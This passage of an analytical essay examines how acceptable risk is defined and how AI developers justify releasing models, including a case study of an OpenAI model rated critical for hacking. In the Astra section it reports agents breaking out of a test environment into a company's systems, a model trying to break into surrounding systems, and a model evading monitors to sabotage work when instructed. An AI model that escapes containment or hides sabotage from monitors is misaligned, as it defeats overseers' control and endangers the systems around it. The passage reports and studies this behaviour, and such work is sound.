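People can also close the gap between actual and acceptable risk by deciding to accept more risk. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Pairs of rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people kept widening the range of damage they considered normal. According to *Safety Culture*, they first accepted heat on the primary ring, then erosion of it, gas leaking past it, gas reaching the secondary ring, and finally erosion of the secondary ring. In January 1986 a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

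A fixed target would also be wrong. Tolerable risk depends on society's values and on the available alternatives, and both change. Human drivers in America had a much lower death rate in 2013 than in 1994, so a self-driving car that was good enough by the older standard might not be by the newer one. The concept of safety in AI has also widened, as Fearnley and Habli describe, so a developer can miss a target it met a few years ago even though its product is no worse.

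The reasons for a change and its timing help distinguish a fair revision from an excuse. Suppose the hospital finds that keeping dangerous delays below 0.5 a month takes so many nurses that patients on other wards suffer. If it publishes the figures, consults patients' representatives and raises the limit to 0.7, it is responding to new evidence about the old limit's effect on other patients. Declaring one delay a month normal after missing the limit for three months would be an excuse, because the hospital would have learned only that it missed the limit. A revision is more likely to be fair if the same reasoning would have led the hospital to tighten the limit had the results been better than expected.

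A developer that quietly relaxes its own limit does not meet Habli's condition that the people affected take part in the decision, even if the new limit is reasonable.

Sometimes the dispute is about whether to express the target as a rate or a yearly total. In the worked case, the company could ask the regulator to judge it by the share of dangerous requests its safeguards stop, which is still 99%. Road statistics count deaths per mile because people who drive more also get more out of driving. But the victims of poisoners gain nothing from the growth in requests for poison, so what matters to them is the yearly total, which has risen from 1 to 16.

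### How people respond to protection

Better protection can lead people to take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. Rasmussen mentions ships' radar and anti-lock car brakes as cases where people adapted to a wider safety margin by using it up, like the drivers in Hansson's example.

A gain in protection is easily lost if people respond by taking more risk. Suppose new brakes shorten a car's braking distance by 20%. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a driver who goes 12% faster needs as much road to stop as before. The car also carries 25% more energy, which makes a crash worse if the driver doesn't brake in time. Rasmussen warned that an "improvement" may lower safety if it leaves people less room to recover from a mistake.

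Something similar happens behind levees, the banks that keep rivers off low land. Say that 100 houses stand on land that floods in one year out of 20, which means an average of five flooded houses a year. A higher levee reduces the chance to one year in 200, and the average falls to half a house. But the land now looks safe, and people build 900 more houses on it:

1,000 × 1/200 = 5.

The average loss is back where it started, and a single flood now ruins 1,000 houses instead of 100. But each household is ten times less likely to be flooded in a given year than the original ones were. Whether the levee made the town safer depends on the measure used: the risk to a household, the average total loss or the loss in the worst year. This is why HSE had limits both for individuals and for large accidents.

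In the hospital, the equivalent of faster driving is a nurse who trusts a better tool more. Suppose the vendor halves the tool's wrong rankings of critically ill patients from 5% to 2.5%, and the nurse, seeing fewer mistakes, now catches only 60% of them instead of 80%:

200 × 0.025 × (1 − 0.6) = 2.

Two patients a month still get through, as in the first calculation. These numbers are invented, and people seldom offset a protective measure so exactly. How much they offset it depends partly on what they notice. A driver who doesn't know the car has stronger doors can't drive faster because of them. Testing the tool alone would miss any change in how the nurse works, so the hospital has to test the nurse and the tool together after the nurse has had time to get used to the new version.

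### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

In 2026, AI made one part of a feedback loop, finding security flaws in software, much faster than the rest. Attackers can use these flaws to steal data or take over computers. In April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find such flaws. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect. The maintainers who look after this software are often volunteers.

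In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's May figures with a mailing list of security specialists. Anthropic (2026) has since published its November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
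| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. The share of flaws they had fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled.

A widely reported estimate is much lower. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Dividing by all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which doesn't make its numbers wrong but may explain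 its harsh tone.

VulnCheck is right that the loop is backed up. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the findings by November. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that limited human capacity to validate findings was holding it back. It had earlier described designing and installing fixes as part of the same bottleneck.

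Its new service lets maintainers request unchecked reports, which they then have to check themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 34 reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Every false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a fix. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks each finding and attaches proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. This saves the maintainers time, but someone still has to do the checking.

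The backlog does not measure harm. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had used. This is somewhat reassuring if safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. But each unfixed flaw is a gap in protection that others can also find. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else would find them first. Even after a fix is released, people remain unprotected until they install it.

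Software that connects AI models to other systems has the same problem. Researchers at another firm, Alt Security, found dozens of flaws in software built on a connection standard that Anthropic introduced. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that developers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, while many of those reported privately remained unfixed.

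### Societal resilience to AI

If people can't fix every flaw in time, they can still prepare to limit the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or on keeping models away from dangerous users.

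The hospital's second look after half an hour helps a patient who was ranked wrongly, whatever caused the error. Similarly, a hospital that can restore its records within a day is better protected against an attacker, whichever AI model the attacker uses, if any.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster instead of treating their length as fixed.

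One objection is that society may not adjust in time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that the use of AI in America's critical infrastructure is already outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, supports efforts to slow the release of increasingly unsafe models, which would allow time to develop safer designs and for regulation to catch up.

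In the worked case, if dangerous requests doubled every year instead of every six months, there would be 400 a year after two years, not 1,600. Four would get through if the safeguards did not improve, and cutting their failure rate to 0.25% would reduce that to one. Slower growth and faster adjustment therefore work well together. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object only when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They differ from Scott mainly on how much time society needs. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, whether AI would progress gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt. The case for slowing down beforehand grows stronger as a sudden jump becomes more likely.

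Society can learn from accidents to improve protection only if it survives them. Rasmussen distinguished hazards by how people can control them. Frequent small accidents at work provide enough data to guide improvements, and a plane crash or a hotel fire can lead to better designs. But designers of nuclear plants can't wait for meltdowns to learn from. They have to predict how an accident could happen, build several independent defences, and check in operation that each one is as reliable as they assumed. Resilience to the worst harms people fear from AI would have to work the same way, relying on exercises and tests of each defence instead of lessons from disasters.

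The consultant Mark Neely, who agrees with most of the argument, concedes that organisations which redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) replies that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't help a hospital work out which of its rules are mere habit. Before dropping a rule, the hospital should find out what that rule has been preventing. This can be difficult, because a rule that works well leaves few incidents to show its effect.

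Relying on resilience also leaves much of the work to people who did not create the risk. Maintainers of open-source software have to deal with thousands of reports they didn't ask for, and they can't control how quickly the next model finds more flaws.

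## What AI developers rely on when they call a model safe

What a developer decides before releasing its next model partly determines how much work the model creates for those maintainers. The leading developers publish frameworks for that decision. They justify a release mainly by arguing either that the model can't do serious harm (an argument from weakness) or that it could, but protective measures will stop it (an argument from safeguards).

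### How AI bodies word it

Official bodies don't agree on what kind of thing AI safety is. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it used "AI safety" to mean the work of understanding, preventing and mitigating harm from AI. This definition describes an activity, which people can carry out even while the danger grows. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime.

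Two American policy texts both describe safety as a condition but cover different harms. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint was meant to keep the risks of normal use, including discrimination, below an acceptable threshold. The bill was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A triage tool that made psychiatric patients wait longer could be unsafe by the Blueprint's standard even if it met the bill's.

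Developers' frameworks mostly set out what must be true before a model is deployed, which amounts to a working definition of safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which Singhal quotes.

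| Document | What it asks for | What kind of thing that is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A "strong argument" that people or AI systems won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | A condition, and the work of arguing for it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A capability, judged by the condition it produces |
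| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels" | A condition |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Protection against models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct them or shut them down | A capability |

The Preparedness Framework combines a means (safeguards) with a result (a small enough risk), much as Habli does. The Frontier Governance Framework comes close to defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The DeepMind passage is narrower, because criminals can use a model to do harm even when its operators are fully able to shut it down.

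### Weakness and safeguards as grounds for release

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked.

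The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause harm fits the definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it needs no safeguards against doing so. But it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, using the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

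Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous becomes less convincing as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, so that it did not depend only on the claim that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

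An argument from safeguards suits the protection definition because it relies on measures that exist and work. OpenAI lists several safeguards that could stop a malicious user. The model may refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it, monitors may catch misuse in time, or the company may give access only to people it trusts. OpenAI also lists safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own, including training it to behave as intended, monitoring what it does and cutting off its access to the outside world.

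That second list also includes the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks on its own, which is an argument from weakness. So the two grounds can overlap, and a developer may need both for the same model. For example, a model too weak to help with biological weapons may still be good enough at hacking to need safeguards.

### What happened when GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

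A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage before it is released. The 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had this ability, but it could already no longer argue that the model was safe because it was too weak, since that argument requires showing that the ability is absent.

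OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The need for such controls had recently become clear when AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

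On a strict reading, the framework called for a halt to all development until a standard for Critical safeguards existed. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, and that the work it continued had to meet its new controls. Even so, OpenAI was writing the standard when it already had a model that needed it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. In case Astra had seen the answers during training, OpenAI then built a test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

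The same document says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released the model two days later. In less than a month, the case for releasing Astra had come to depend on the safeguards OpenAI had built around the model and trained into it.

One piece of evidence is a test in which people try to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of

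41 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 4.8.

But Astra is also better at hacking. If its help is more than about five times as dangerous as Sol's, refusals alone leave more risk than before. OpenAI also uses automatic filters, looks for misuse afterwards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The test figures don't show how much risk remains after all these safeguards, because they don't include how many attackers will try or how much damage a successful attack would do.

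OpenAI also tested what Astra might do without a malicious user. The tests tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught.

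OpenAI points out that these failures came mainly from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The monitors may therefore be needed less often, but their purpose is to catch a model that misbehaves despite its training, and this layer of protection had become weaker in the first model OpenAI rated as Critical.

### How much risk the frameworks accept

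Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer, because it bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels and requires it to record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. But its section on accepting risk gives no figure for the acceptable level. HSE's proposed limit for major industrial sites specified both a number of deaths, 50, and a frequency, once in 5,000 years. OpenAI uses almost the same number of deaths but no frequency, so a reader can't tell whether it would accept such an incident once in 50 years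 or once in 5,000. Meta's framework has a similar gap, according to Singhal. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" but decides for itself what is acceptable.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

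Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer's model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year and lets 1% through, which makes 10. A rival's equally capable model lets 5% through. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all those users switch to the rival, the number that get through rises to

1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

If fewer than one in five of them switch, though, fewer than 10 requests get through and the withdrawal reduces harm. The argument is also much weaker for a developer whose rivals have nothing as capable. Anthropic accepts this last point. If it has a significant lead with a model that can automate AI research, its policy commits it to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

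The policy now requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards, and on whether the benefits justify it. A risk can be large and still worth taking, as with the dying patient's operation. Anthropic does promise to say so when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given other companies' models. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

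A developer that can't make either argument can hold the model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The pause is a decision about risk, but without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell what would have to change for it to end.

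### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A developer can also try to make a model weaker on purpose. Suppose a company removes texts about cyberattacks from the training data of its next model. The new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would otherwise have scored, but the previous model scored only 30%.

Removing the texts about attacks doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the model still gains 50 points over the previous one, compared with 60 without the removal. Much of the hacking ability could well survive in a real case too, because the company removes texts about attacks but leaves the ability to program. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. OpenAI saw Astra improve at coding and hacking together.

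Suppose the company then makes the model's weights public. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Any filters or monitoring on the company's own service don't apply to those copies, and the company can't withdraw them if someone finds a new danger.

Every copy of the model keeps the gap in its knowledge and any refusals that the company trained into it. But users can train the refusals away and train the model on the attack material that the company left out, so the score of 80% is not an upper limit on what a copy can do. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that testers retrain a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights. Changing a copy cannot remove protections on the victims' side, such as updated software and backups.

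The fall in the score is also a poor measure of how much the risk fell. Suppose a serious attack takes five steps, each about as hard as an average task in the test, and the model's success at each step is independent of the others. The table shows how often the model would complete all five.

| Version | Score | One try at each step | Two tries at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 30% | 0.2% | 3% |
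| New model as released | 80% | 33% | 82% |
| New model without the removal | 90% | 59% | 95% |

If the attacker has one try at each step, the removal prevents more than two fifths of the successful attacks, but with two tries it prevents only about one in seven. In both cases the released model is far more dangerous than the one before it. Real attacks don't consist of average test tasks, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that the same 10 points can mean a large or a small reduction in risk.

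The score also leaves out how many people will try to misuse the model, what they will attack and how well those targets are defended. Defenders can use the model too. If criminals already have an equally good model from someone else, releasing this one may add little risk. The removal makes the model somewhat worse at hacking, but neither the score nor the removal shows whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

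### What the critics object to

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced the established meaning of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", with tests of alignment and capability. In an earlier paper, Khlaaf used an automated car to explain the difference. One requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if that would make another driver brake or swerve hard. The car could reach the correct lane, as its designers intended, and still cause a crash on the way.

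Developers can answer that they intend their models to avoid harm as well as to obey. OpenAI's list of safeguards describes an aligned model as one that applies human values in new situations so that it doesn't cause harm. Khlaaf anticipated this reply and argued that well-meant specifications still produce unexplored hazards, especially in complex systems. With the triage tool, for example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction can be harmed even if the tool predicts exactly what its designers specified. Alignment is better seen as one protective measure among several, as it is in OpenAI's framework.

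Khlaaf and West also object to how the use of safety cases has changed. Traditionally, people first decide how much risk to tolerate, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within that limit. In the version of Google DeepMind's framework that they examined, developers instead use a safety case to set the target for how robust the safeguards should be. A developer that sets its target while working out what it can show may end up with one that its system already meets.

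They are right that the missing limit is a serious gap. Their complaint that developers don't say what "catastrophe" means is less fair, at least for OpenAI, which puts figures on severe harm but doesn't say how often it would accept such harm. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise approves of the company's directions for preventing misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

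Singhal goes further and says that current practice makes the model secure but doesn't make the whole system safe. On this account, security means enforcing the owner's policy, while safety means that society tolerates the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it. A developer writes the thresholds, tests whether its model stays within them and judges the result. It can comply fully with its framework while people are harmed by uses that the framework doesn't cover.

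Singhal compares this with a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure, but people are safe from guns only if they don't shoot one another, which depends on laws, training and social norms. Singhal also warns that a flaw in a model's training reaches every copy at once, as a faulty update would reach a whole fleet of robotaxis. The copies would all miss the same mistakes, whereas in a hospital one person may catch another's.

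The contrast is too sharp in places. OpenAI's frameworks do require an assessment of the remaining risk of harm, and monitoring after release covers what users do with the model as well as the model itself. Singhal also concedes that a security mechanism can lower real risk, and denies only that it proves the risk acceptable. Habli's distinction between means and result leads to the same conclusion. The more important part of the criticism is that a company that both writes the policy and judges whether it has followed it has an interest in both decisions. Laws that only require companies to publish and follow their own frameworks do not change this.

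Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the focus on models in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Someone planning email fraud may ask a model for a polite message containing a link. The message is harmless in itself, and the danger is in the linked website, which the model has no access to. No training could enable the model to distinguish this request from an honest business's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

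The argument that safety depends on context is convincing for fraud, where context makes nearly all the difference. It is less convincing for detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus, which are hazardous in almost anyone's hands. A lack of capability can also be close to a property of the model. A model that knows no biology won't help with a virus in any setting unless somebody retrains it or connects it to better tools. OpenAI's framework partly reflects the point about context, since it requires a new assessment when the company changes how people can use a model, even if the model stays the same.

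### Why developers work this way

The developers' main defence is that they can't calculate the risks that critics want them to limit. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of hazards, and the worst harms have no precedent. OpenAI tracks a danger in its framework only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way without advanced AI, so OpenAI can't use past accidents to estimate how often any of the tracked dangers will occur.

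Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. It tried to be more exact in its first policy, which required a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, between a model and the next danger level. It replaced that rule in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the margin confidently. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask what a developer has to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover.

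Developers can, by contrast, build, test and improve safeguards. OpenAI's procedure is to list the ways severe harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a related reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: whether someone can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on which safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

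These are good reasons to work on safeguards and not to pretend to know a probability. AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion for the Therac-25 did not protect anyone. Requiring exact risk estimates for AI models could produce many more figures like it.

A government can set a limit on how often it would tolerate an AI-assisted attack that kills 50 people, even before anyone can show that a model meets that limit. The public would then know when a developer's evidence falls short. If the only standard is that safeguards be sufficient, a developer under pressure to release a model can decide that its existing safeguards are enough, and may sincerely believe it.

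Anthropic agrees that developers shouldn't be the ones to decide. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. This is close to what Khlaaf and West want, although they would also have elected representatives and regulators set the limit.

Developers could connect the safeguards they test to the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI already decides how well each safeguard has to work. It could also publish how many successful attacks a year it would tolerate, how many attempts it expects, and how it derives the required performance from those two numbers. Both would be rough, and the expected number of attempts might be wrong by a factor of ten. But outsiders could then check the reasoning and dispute the numbers, and the company would have to revise its safeguards if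 attempts were more frequent than it had assumed.
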